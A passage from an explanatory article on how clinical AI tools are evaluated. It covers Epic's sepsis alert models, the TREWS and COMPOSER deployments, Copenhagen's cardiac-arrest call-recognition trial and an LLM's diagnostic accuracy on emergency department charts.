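The patients and the software were identical in every row, so the choice of answer key alone moved the AUROC by 0.09.

The official onset also tends to come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians probably suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case for a survey than they would on a busy shift, but a model that alerts three hours before the official onset could still be four hours late by these clinicians' standards.

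Sepsis-3 also counts only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed goes into the data as a non-case. A warning would have mattered most for these patients, but if a model gave one, it would be scored as a false alarm.

### How an alert model scores a patient

The most widely used sepsis models come from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records. About every 15 minutes, the software uses the data currently in a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses a threshold, such as 6, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert.

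| Time | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A woman arrives with a cough and a slight fever. | 2 |
| 11:15 | Her pulse is faster. | 4 |
| 11:30 | A doctor thinks she looks ill and orders blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. | 4 |
| 11:45 | The software reads the new orders. | 9 |
| 12:30 | A kidney test result completes the criteria for sepsis. | 12 |
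| 16:00 | She is on a ward, having treatment. | 20 |

An evaluator has to reduce these scores to a single result, usually by taking the highest score before onset. In this case, the highest is the 9 at 11:45. It counts as a successful prediction because it came 45 minutes before the official onset, even though the doctor had acted 15 minutes before that score.

### The original Epic Sepsis Model

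Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. This was external validation, a test on patients from a place or period that the developers had not used to build the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63.

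The model performed worse at its working threshold than its AUROC of 0.63 might lead readers to expect. It triggered alerts for 6,971 patients (18%). Sepsis developed in 2,552 patients, and the model flagged 843 of them in advance, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported that the tool had identified 63% of cases, a common misreading of AUROC that nearly doubles the real figure.

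All but 183 of the 843 were already getting antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Epic and the University of Michigan reported different figures partly because they defined sepsis differently. According to Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay but not when it started, so it is a poor way to tell an early warning from a late one. A better benchmark could have caught this without a trial or new patients, since the Michigan researchers needed only old records and a definition of sepsis that included when it began.

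### Predictions that depend on clinicians' judgment

The 2021 study gave the model credit for alerts like the one at 11:45. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) removed that credit in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they looked for four signs that staff already suspected sepsis: orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers then scored the original Epic model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

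| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The last positive predictive value is close to the share of all patients who developed sepsis (4.9%), so a patient whom the model flagged before the doctors acted was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

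The natural explanation is that the model relied on doctors' orders, which reflected their own suspicion of sepsis. Its inputs even included antibiotics. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, an error in which a model gets information from the future. An antibiotic order placed at 11:30 is already in the record at 11:45, so a check for leakage would find nothing wrong with a prediction that used it then, but the prediction would still be useless to the doctor who placed the order.

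Orders can carry a lot of information about a patient. Yang and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. What staff do for a patient reflects what they have noticed, including skin colour and laboured breathing, which experienced clinicians rely on but records capture badly.

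I would not, however, put the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47 down to this. Predicting anything earlier is harder.

The record of a typical patient with sepsis held 22 orders by the time the first order came, and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. On a crude reading, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop comes from the difficulty of early prediction and 0.06 from its reliance on orders. Yang and colleagues warn against taking such subtraction literally, because each cut-off changes which patients and scores are compared.

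The last cut-off may also be too strict. Lactate was the first sign in 47.1% of sepsis cases, but 38.0% of lactate orders came from order sets, which bundle several tests together, so some of those doctors may not have suspected sepsis. Even a doctor who did might be called away before prescribing anything, and a late alert could then serve as a reminder. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the same model improved patients' outcomes. At least one randomised trial supports this claim.

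### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a weighted sum and is trained on cases that meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can retune it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the main independent test. It covered 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems just after each had switched to the new version. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

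That is much better than 0.47, and a weak restriction doesn't seem to explain it. At Oregon Health & Science University, the cut-off shortened the median warning from 10.3 hours to 3.4, so it must have removed many late scores, yet the AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. The new model apparently detects something before clinicians act on it.

Dutta and colleagues got a less reassuring result in Massachusetts, where the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order. Keeping only predictions from before the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but this removed almost nothing because they had dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or antibiotics. Another accuracy measure, which gives more weight to false alarms, improved under the lactate restriction, which suggests that the restriction had changed the mix of patients,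 as Yang and colleagues warn.

These figures depend heavily on the mix of patients. In Dutta's data, 68% of visits were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. A model gets a high AUROC partly by ranking people with pneumonia above people with sprained wrists. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are the ones doctors worry about, the AUROC was 0.75.

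The same effect makes the new version's improvement look larger than it is. The Michigan studies of the original model covered inpatients, while Wong and colleagues included everyone who came through the emergency department. They also ran the original model in the background on the same patients, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version scored higher at every site, but the fair comparison is with those scores, not 0.63.

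Performance also varied with the hospital. The two systems that contributed only large referral centres had the lowest AUROCs. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the original model also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. To catch 60% of cases, the new model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or alert on far too many.

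The 60% figure doesn't cover all sepsis patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged at most about 42% of the total in advance. Staff may well recognise many of the excluded patients without an alert, since they are ill on arrival, but those cases don't count as detections by the model.

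Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the new version reduces deaths, and they say other researchers still need to do so.

### Alert burden and alert fatigue

Alert burden is the number of warnings staff must deal with in a given time, including false ones. At Michigan's rates, a hospital with 200 eligible patients a day would have about 8 with sepsis. The updated model would flag 38 patients, 5 of them correctly. If staff spent five minutes on each of the other 33, false alarms would take two and three-quarter hours a day.

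This assumes one alert per patient. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median Michigan patient had 93 scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals, with its scores hidden from staff. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when evaluated once per patient, but 0.62 when evaluated hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

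Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method makes the model look better than it is. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly went home within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

The AUROC of 0.62 that Tuttle's team reported is probably low. Wong and colleagues, who also scored individual predictions, got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Tufts, which runs the three hospitals, had not retuned the model. Tuttle's team also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, so the fact that most sepsis appears early could not raise the score. The two studies agree much more closely on false alarms.

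| Model | How the study counted | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan, 2021 study | Once per patient | 7 |
| Updated, Wong and colleagues | Once per patient | 3 to 7 |
| Updated, Tuttle and colleagues | Once per patient | 6 |
| Updated, Wong and colleagues | Every score, sepsis within 12 hours | 20 to 34 |
| Updated, Tuttle and colleagues | Every hour, sepsis within 8 hours | 24 |

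Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, but this doesn't make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms often silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

The alerts are also most frequent at a bad time, when staff are meeting the patient and forming a first impression. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours crossed the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards.

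People who hear many false alarms start to ignore all of them, which is called alert fatigue. This is a sensible response to experience, because someone who dismisses every alert from a system with six false alerts per true one will be right six times out of seven. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. If a model caught 60% of cases and staff responded to a random 13% of its alerts, the alerts would lead to action in about 8% of cases. Staff don't ignore alerts at random, however, and some of the alerts they skip are for patients they are already treating.

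### Deployments with lower mortality

Few researchers have studied how sepsis alerts affect patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of models for emergency care, and only three of the studies had measured any effect on treatment or outcomes. Two of those three were of TREWS and COMPOSER, the best-known successes.

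Developers at Johns Hopkins University built TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, with nurses and intensive care doctors. Adams and colleagues (2022) used it to monitor 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

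Clinicians, rather than chance, determined which alerts were confirmed quickly, and this can bias the comparison. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have textbook sepsis, with a 10% risk of death, and half have a confusing picture, with a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the textbook alerts and 40% of the confusing ones. Mortality would then be 13.3% in the quickly confirmed group and 17.5% in the other, a difference of 4.2 points, even if quick confirmation had no effect on survival.

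Adjustment can correct for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how confusing a patient looked or how overstretched the team was that night. A team with time to answer an alert probably has time to do other things well too, which could make the study overstate the benefit. If staff responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death, the study would instead understate it.

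Both groups also had TREWS. The comparison is between fast and slow responses to an alert, so it can't measure what would have happened without the system. Even without TREWS, there would sometimes have been alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital that, before TREWS, had a simpler pop-up that fired whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria.

Boussina and colleagues compared periods with and without the COMPOSER alert at two emergency departments in San Diego. The study included 6,217 sepsis patients and covered 705 days before the alert went live in December 2022 and 145 days after. They used a statistical model and data from the earlier period to forecast what mortality would have been without the alert, allowing for season, age, severity of illness and crowding. The forecast was 11.4% and actual mortality was 9.5%, a difference of 1.9 points,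 which corresponds to 22 fewer deaths.

The alert's design addressed several of the problems with Epic's. It went to nurses, because doctors there may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see it only if they had the right record open. It did not fire if staff had already started the standard set of sepsis treatments. The software also did not score patients unlike those it had been trained on. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach, which was developed to reduce false alarms. Before launch, doctors reviewed the software's output in a silent trial and had the developers adjust it. The system produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses closed only 5.9% of them without giving a response.

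The mortality figure is less certain. Actual mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The other 1.1 points of the estimated effect come from a statistical model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The forecast may be right, since the period after launch was mostly winter, when sepsis patients do worse, but more than half of the effect depends on it. The fall was also statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

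The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high given the number of alerts. In earlier work, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, so the roughly 1,100 alerts in this period would have identified some 225 patients with sepsis. At the forecast death rate, about 26 of those patients would have died, and the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. The alerts may have been more accurate in use or have picked out sicker patients. The launch may also have made staff more watchful for sepsis in general, as Boussina and colleagues suggest. Chance or a change in the patients may account for some of the 22. Still, the share of patients who received the full set of treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, so care probably improved.

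Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but those so far have been small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes two in emergency patients. One, with 598 patients at a single US centre, tested Epic's original model together with an automatic notice to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The other, in a Thai hospital, used a model with an AUROC of 0.93. More patients got antibiotics within an hour (68.4% against 60.1%), but the median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

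The model with the poor reputation saved about 42 minutes at the US centre, while the model with the excellent AUROC saved 4 at the Thai hospital. The Thai hospital was already fast, so there was little delay to remove, whereas patients at the US centre had been waiting three hours. Notifying the pharmacists may also have helped, because it gave a second person a reason to speed up the antibiotics.

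## Recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls

Staff treating sepsis usually have hours, but a dispatcher has about a minute to recognise a cardiac arrest. In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient will die unless someone acts quickly. Survival drops by 10% with each minute of delay, according to *Professor Karen Smith*, a Heart Foundation page about an Australian dispatch project. Outside hospital, often only the caller can start chest compressions in time. The dispatcher has to work out what has happened, send an ambulance and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

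### What the dispatcher has to go on

Dispatchers ask whether the patient is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues) reviewed the research on what helps and hinders dispatchers, and breathing was the obstacle that studies described most often. Many patients keep gasping for a while after the heart stops, which doctors call agonal breathing, and a frightened caller may sincerely report that the patient is breathing. Agonal breathing occurs in about 55% of witnessed arrests, so a caller who saw the collapse can be harder to help than one who found the patient later.

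Some callers are in a different room from the patient or can't reach them at all. Dispatchers recognised between 46% and 98% of cardiac arrests in the studies cited in *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle*.

### The 2014 recordings

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software could recognise cardiac arrest better than Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. The study ran the calls the service received in 2014 through a model built by Corti, a Danish company. The model turns speech into text and estimates from the text whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The study scored it only on recordings that Corti had not used to train it. After exclusions, such as calls where someone had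 already started CPR, 108,607 calls remained, of which 918 were arrests.

| Measure | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The model recognised 107 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. On calls where both recognised the arrest, the model was faster by an average of 26 seconds. This is larger than the difference between their median times because the model saved the most time on calls where dispatchers were slow.

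The 84.1% figure does not show dispatchers how many diagnoses the model could add, because an alert can add one only when the dispatcher has missed the arrest. The model flagged 117 of the 253 arrests that dispatchers had missed (46%), compared with 655 of the 665 they had recognised themselves (98%).

The 98% may also overstate how well the model performs. Its yes-or-no classification was made at the end of the recording, using both sides of the conversation. Once a dispatcher has recognised an arrest, the rest of the recording is likely to contain instructions for chest compressions. The model could therefore be drawing on the dispatcher's own judgement, much as the sepsis models drew on doctors' orders. This can't fully explain the result, since the model was often faster than the dispatcher and found 117 arrests that no dispatcher had recognised. But Blomberg and colleagues don't report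 how well it performs on the caller's words alone.

### Why four flags in five were false

Although the model had a specificity of 97.3%, only 21% of the calls it flagged involved a cardiac arrest. It correctly flagged 772 arrests, but it also wrongly flagged 2.7% of the 107,689 calls without an arrest, or about 2,910, for a total of roughly 3,680 flags.

The table keeps the model's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only how common arrests are.

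| Arrests per 1,000 calls | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (Copenhagen) | 7 | 27 | 21% |
| 50 | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| 100 | 84 | 24 | 78% |
| 500 | 421 | 14 | 97% |

The bottom row shows the results a developer would get from a test set with equal numbers of arrests and other calls. The software is the same in the top and bottom rows.

Cardiac arrests were so rare among the Copenhagen calls that a small difference in specificity meant many more false alarms. The model's specificity was 1.5 percentage points below the dispatchers', which comes to about 1,600 more false alarms a year, or 15 for each additional arrest it found. At the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of 99.3% for half of the calls it flagged to be actual arrests.

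Blomberg and colleagues argued that false alarms needn't be a serious problem, because emergency services accept some of them for cardiac arrest and a flag could simply prompt the dispatcher to ask again about breathing and consciousness. That is a reasonable hope, but recordings can't show how dispatchers would respond to a flag.

### The randomised trial

The same researchers then tested the model on live calls in the Copenhagen dispatch centre from September 2018 to December 2019 (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). The model recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the system recorded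 the time of the alert but didn't show it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor's car at once.

The computer randomised 5,242 calls. Most were not cardiac arrests, and the analysis covered the 654 confirmed arrests that met the trial's criteria.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
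| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the paper reports P = 0.15, while a standard test on the published counts gives about 0.23. Survival was not one of the trial's outcomes. Heartbeat returned in 31.8% of patients with alerts and 28.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

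The model performed as well on live calls as expected from its results on recordings, with a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%. These results are impressive by the usual standards of external validation, but the model made no measurable difference to the patients' care.

The model also failed to process a quarter of all calls because its servers had too little capacity and kept going down. The outages affected the same proportion of arrest calls as other calls, so the model would have flagged about 64% of arrests across all calls the centre received. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests in the calls the model did process.

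### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests that the model flagged, which largely explains the trial's result. Without an alert, they recognised 90.5% of them, so acting on every alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, roughly the gap in sensitivity between the model and dispatchers in the earlier study. But that gap was for all arrests, and the trial could enrol only flagged ones, so the planned difference was slightly larger than the maximum possible.

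The trial's result was predictable from the 2014 recordings. Dispatchers had recognised 655 of the 772 arrests the model flagged (85%), so its alerts could raise recognition of those arrests by at most 15 percentage points. A benchmark that reported the model's performance on the calls dispatchers got wrong would have made it obvious how modest the possible gain was.

The rise from 85% to 90.5% suggests that the dispatchers' baseline had improved, although the trial also excluded some calls that the earlier study had included, such as repeat calls about the same patient. The alerts may have contributed to the rise. Every dispatcher took calls in both groups, and seeing a few correct alerts might have made them quicker to suspect an arrest when no alert appeared. Blomberg and colleagues list this as a weakness. If it happened, the trial would understate the benefit of the alerts, but measuring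 by how much would require a comparison with dispatchers who had never seen them.

Late alerts are a weaker explanation. On average, the alert came 83 seconds into the call and the dispatcher recognised the arrest at 103 seconds, so responding to the alert immediately could have saved 20 seconds. But dispatchers who could see the alert still took 20 seconds after it to recognise the arrest, compared with 22 seconds when it was hidden. These are averages, however, and some alerts may well have come after the dispatcher had recognised the arrest. Even the average alert was late by the American Heart Association's standard, which is to send help within 60 seconds of the call, although about 15 seconds of each Copenhagen call went on a handover from the police.

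In 22 calls, dispatchers did not act on the alert on their screen and never recognised the arrest. At the control group's rate, they would have missed about 30 of 318 arrests, so the alerts may have helped them recognise about eight more, or none.

It is unclear why dispatchers didn't act on the alerts, but one possible reason is that they rarely saw a useful one. Of the alerts, 82% were false, and most of the true ones came when the dispatcher had already recognised the arrest. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show an alert, perhaps 30, or about one in 85, involved an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. Alert fatigue from volume seems unlikely, since the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day.

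The calls where the model's help would have mattered were also the difficult ones. In the 2014 study, when only the model recognised the arrest, the caller was at the patient's side 67% of the time, compared with 83% when the dispatcher recognised it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the tool did not explain its predictions, so the alert gave dispatchers no way to settle their doubts on such calls. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

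Finally, the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. If the observed difference of 2.6 points is real, a trial would need about 1,750 arrests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting that many at Copenhagen's pace would take about seven years.

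The data therefore suggest that the software had limited room to improve recognition and that dispatchers made little use of its alerts, but the effects of learning and chance remain unclear. The data also provide little evidence about centres with weaker dispatchers. A centre that recognises half its arrests would have far more to gain from the same software if its staff believed the alerts.

A service could also require dispatchers to act on every alert. If dispatchers had done so in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Some services might accept this, but it would be a new dispatch policy with its own risks for other patients waiting for an ambulance.

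In the alert group, the larger gap came after recognition. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests, but they gave no CPR instructions in 90 of the 296 they recognised. Some callers couldn't reach the patient, and others may have been unable or unwilling to start CPR. A more sensitive model would not have helped these 90 patients, because dispatchers had already recognised their arrests.

### Dispatch software since the trial

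The Australian state of Victoria planned a randomised trial of a similar tool. According to a government announcement, Lily D'Ambrosio's *Cutting Edge Technology Helping Paramedics Save Lives*, the tool would save 185 more lives a year. Victoria has about 6,500 cardiac arrests a year, and call-takers had historically missed a little over 20% of them, or about 1,300. Even if the tool recognised all of these, their survival rate would have to rise by 14 percentage points to save 185 people. For comparison, survival after all cardiac arrests outside hospital in Sweden is 12% (Byrsell, 2024, *Race against time*). Faster recognition of the other arrests could save some lives too, but the government's estimate looks very optimistic.

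Safer Care Victoria's *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest* reported encouraging early results in August 2021 and expected final outcomes in March 2022, but the project does not seem to have published the final outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2026), a systematic review of 59 studies, includes only three on recognising arrests or speeding up the emergency response, and two of those are the Copenhagen papers. There is still no good evidence that such software has improved recognition, time to compressions or survival on live calls.

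Services have adopted AI anyway, often for jobs other than recognising cardiac arrest. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating it. Staff mostly wanted it to start with routine work such as transcription and translation.

Seattle's fire department began working with Corti before the pandemic, when the company tested its cardiac arrest software on the city's calls. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the live prompts dispatchers have seen since December 2023 instead flag callers with apparently minor problems, who could go to a nurse line rather than get an ambulance right away. A false cardiac arrest alert sends an unnecessary ambulance, whereas a wrong nurse-line prompt can delay help for someone who needs an ambulance.

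Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of both Copenhagen papers, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the line more consistently, but they didn't. Beekman also found that the department had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned of possible bias against people with certain accents or disabilities, and that experts have since called for the city to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation.

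Newer work has moved from recognising cardiac arrest to instructing callers in CPR. UC San Diego's *AI powered CPR coach outperforms 911 dispatchers in guiding bystander resuscitation* describes ChatCPR, an AI agent that scored 100% on checklists based on CPR guidelines and did significantly better than the dispatchers in recordings of real 911 calls. Instruction is a sensible target, since many recognised arrests in Copenhagen never led to instructions. But the callers in those recordings were responding to human dispatchers, so we can't tell how soon they would have started compressions if ChatCPR had instructed them.

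## Diagnosis from emergency department charts

Dispatchers have only a caller's words to go on. Once the patient reaches the emergency department, staff write notes that an LLM can use to suggest a diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can do this well.

### The Boston experiment

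The researchers randomly selected patients who had been admitted to a medical ward or intensive care from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston. They analysed 76 cases. For each, they took the text in the record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission.

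At each point, OpenAI's o1 model and two physicians read the same text and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. The researchers put all the lists into one format to hide their origin. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

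| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The paper reports significant differences at the first two points. This result is strong because the cases were real and had not been rewritten as exam questions, and o1 is unlikely to have seen the hospital's private records in training. The model's lead was largest at triage, when staff know least and may need to act fastest. Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that it coped with unstructured data taken directly from the health record. They call for prospective trials, which would follow new patients while staff use such a system. The result may understate what is now possible, because o1 dates from December 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026.

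o1's lead over the physicians is harder to interpret. At triage, it led Physician 1 by 9 patients and Physician 2 by 13. Both physicians were senior doctors in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Internists usually meet these patients around the time of admission, when Physician 1 was only two patients behind o1. Two people are also too few to represent a profession, and these two differed from each other by 5 to 9 points. The comparison did not include the doctors who had treated the patients and could see them.

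Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test in which 21 LLMs did well with comprehensive information but poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. Both this result and the finding about triage can be true, although they seem to conflict. In Boston, o1 also did worst at triage, where it scored 14.5 points lower than at admission, but the gap was larger for the physicians, at 20 and 24 points.

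### What the chart already contained

The study's 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, lists the nurse's note, the vital signs and a field for a "presumptive diagnosis" in the triage text that readers received. The second text added the emergency doctor's reasoning, and the third included the admitting team's assessment and plan. Like the sepsis models, o1 could therefore use what clinicians already suspected.

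This can't easily explain o1's lead, since the two physicians read the same notes. But it makes the 81.6% at admission less impressive, because by then the treating team had often written down a diagnosis.

The notes also depend on what clinicians chose to ask and examine. In the invented aneurysm case, the chart at 14:05 would not have included the fact that the man was lying very still, because nobody had noticed it yet. A model reading that chart could have listed an aneurysm as a possible diagnosis, but it couldn't have looked at him. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their test used only text, while clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds.

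Doctors often write their notes after deciding on a diagnosis, and they tend to record the facts that turned out to matter. A test built from those notes can therefore be easier than the original diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits medical simulators for this hindsight.

The experiment also left out everyone who went home, and sending home a seriously ill patient is one of the worst mistakes an emergency department can make. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the notes of 3,437 emergency patients at another academic hospital. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5.2's combined score for diagnosis and for deciding where the patient should go next was 87% among the more urgent patients, but 37% among less urgent patients whom doctors had sent home. Most of the errors were on the side of caution. Such errors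 are safer than too little caution, but they would fill beds, and a test limited to admitted patients could not have detected them.

### The cost of a wrong suggestion

A list got full marks if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on it, with no penalty for wrong suggestions. If o1 always listed the maximum of five diagnoses, it made 380 suggestions at triage, of which about 51 (13%) were right or very close. This may be acceptable for a second opinion meant to remind a doctor of possible diagnoses, but the doctor still has to decide which ones to act on. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, listed the right diagnosis in 78% of difficult published cases and ranked it first in 52%.

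*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter posted by allenlimd, objects to similar scoring in other parts of the study. In one case, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The plan scored 1 out of 2, or "helpful". This criticism applies less to the emergency experiment, where lists were limited to five diagnoses, though a physician who named only three had fewer chances to be right.

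Whether a doctor should act on a suggested diagnosis depends on how likely it is and how much harm each possible mistake would do. If missing a condition does harm *M* and testing for it unnecessarily does harm *U*, testing is worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above *U* / (*M* + *U*). If missing a leaking aneurysm is 200 times as harmful as an unnecessary ultrasound, the doctor should scan anyone whose risk is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. On a night when the scan would delay care for sicker patients, an unnecessary one might do five times as much harm, which would raise the threshold to 5/205, or about 2.4%. A patient with a 1% risk should get the scan in the first situation but not in the second, even though the chart and the correct list of diagnoses are the same.

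Brodeur and colleagues came closest to measuring this in a separate experiment on teaching cases, where they counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included. For emergency care, this is arguably a better measure than overall accuracy. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for doctors or the older GPT-4. Each group had at most 18 lists, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

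The researchers describe the emergency experiment as a "proof of concept" and acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgent the case is, what treatment to give immediately and where the patient goes next, rather than the exact diagnosis.

### Cases where experts disagree

Scoring a diagnosis against the final one assumes there was a right answer to find at the time. Early in an emergency, good doctors can read the same facts differently. Even the two graders in Boston, who knew how each case had ended, agreed exactly on a list's score only 54% of the time.

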